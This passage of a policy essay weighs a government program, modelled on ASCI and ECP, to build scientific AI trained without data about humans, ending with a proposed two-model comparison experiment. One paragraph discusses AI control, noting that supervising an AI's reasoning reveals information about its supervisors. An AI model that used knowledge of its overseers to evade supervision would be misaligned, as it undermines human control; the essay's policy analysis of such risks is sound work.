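Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more practical engineering work on AI without human models, an area they considered neglected. Bengio and colleagues hope that policymakers will invest in safer kinds of AI. They also argue that when a possible catastrophe is severe and its likelihood unknown, developers should evaluate the risks before taking them. These are arguments for funding research, but the case for using ASCI and ECP as the template has to be inferred from what those programs did.

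The best argument for a government program to build restricted AI is that agencies would have an alternative if general-purpose models later proved untrustworthy. Companies have little reason to find out how much science an AI can do without knowing about people. The government could find out for about as much as it spent each year on ECP, by buying ordinary AI chips, using data that the laboratories already have, and asking outside experts to judge the results. Even if the alternative were never needed, the program would have produced scientific data and models for other researchers to use.

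Critics of the safety idea reasonably reply that supervising an AI's reasoning gives it information about its supervisors, so developers who want to keep that information from it would have to limit supervision, one of the main ways of controlling it. They also point out that general-purpose models would still exist, and a restricted AI would be little help in making them safe. The same money could pay for research on supervising the systems scientists already use.

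The practical objections are at least as serious. No agency yet needs the restriction, nobody knows how to specify it, and the tests for it would be weak. An expensive program could easily produce a scientific model that was worse than the commercial ones and not clearly safer. Its managers would then face pressure to allow more human data, because that would improve the scores that Congress and the scientists could see.

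The objections rule out a program on ASCI's scale for now but leave room for a smaller experiment. Developers could train two models of the same size, one on a broad scientific collection and the other on the same collection with as much material about people removed as possible. They could compare how well each predicts new measurements and how much each knows about human behavior. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent only about $30 million on the final training runs for a year's models, so this comparison might cost tens of millions of dollars. If the second model lost most of its scientific ability, there would be little point in going further.
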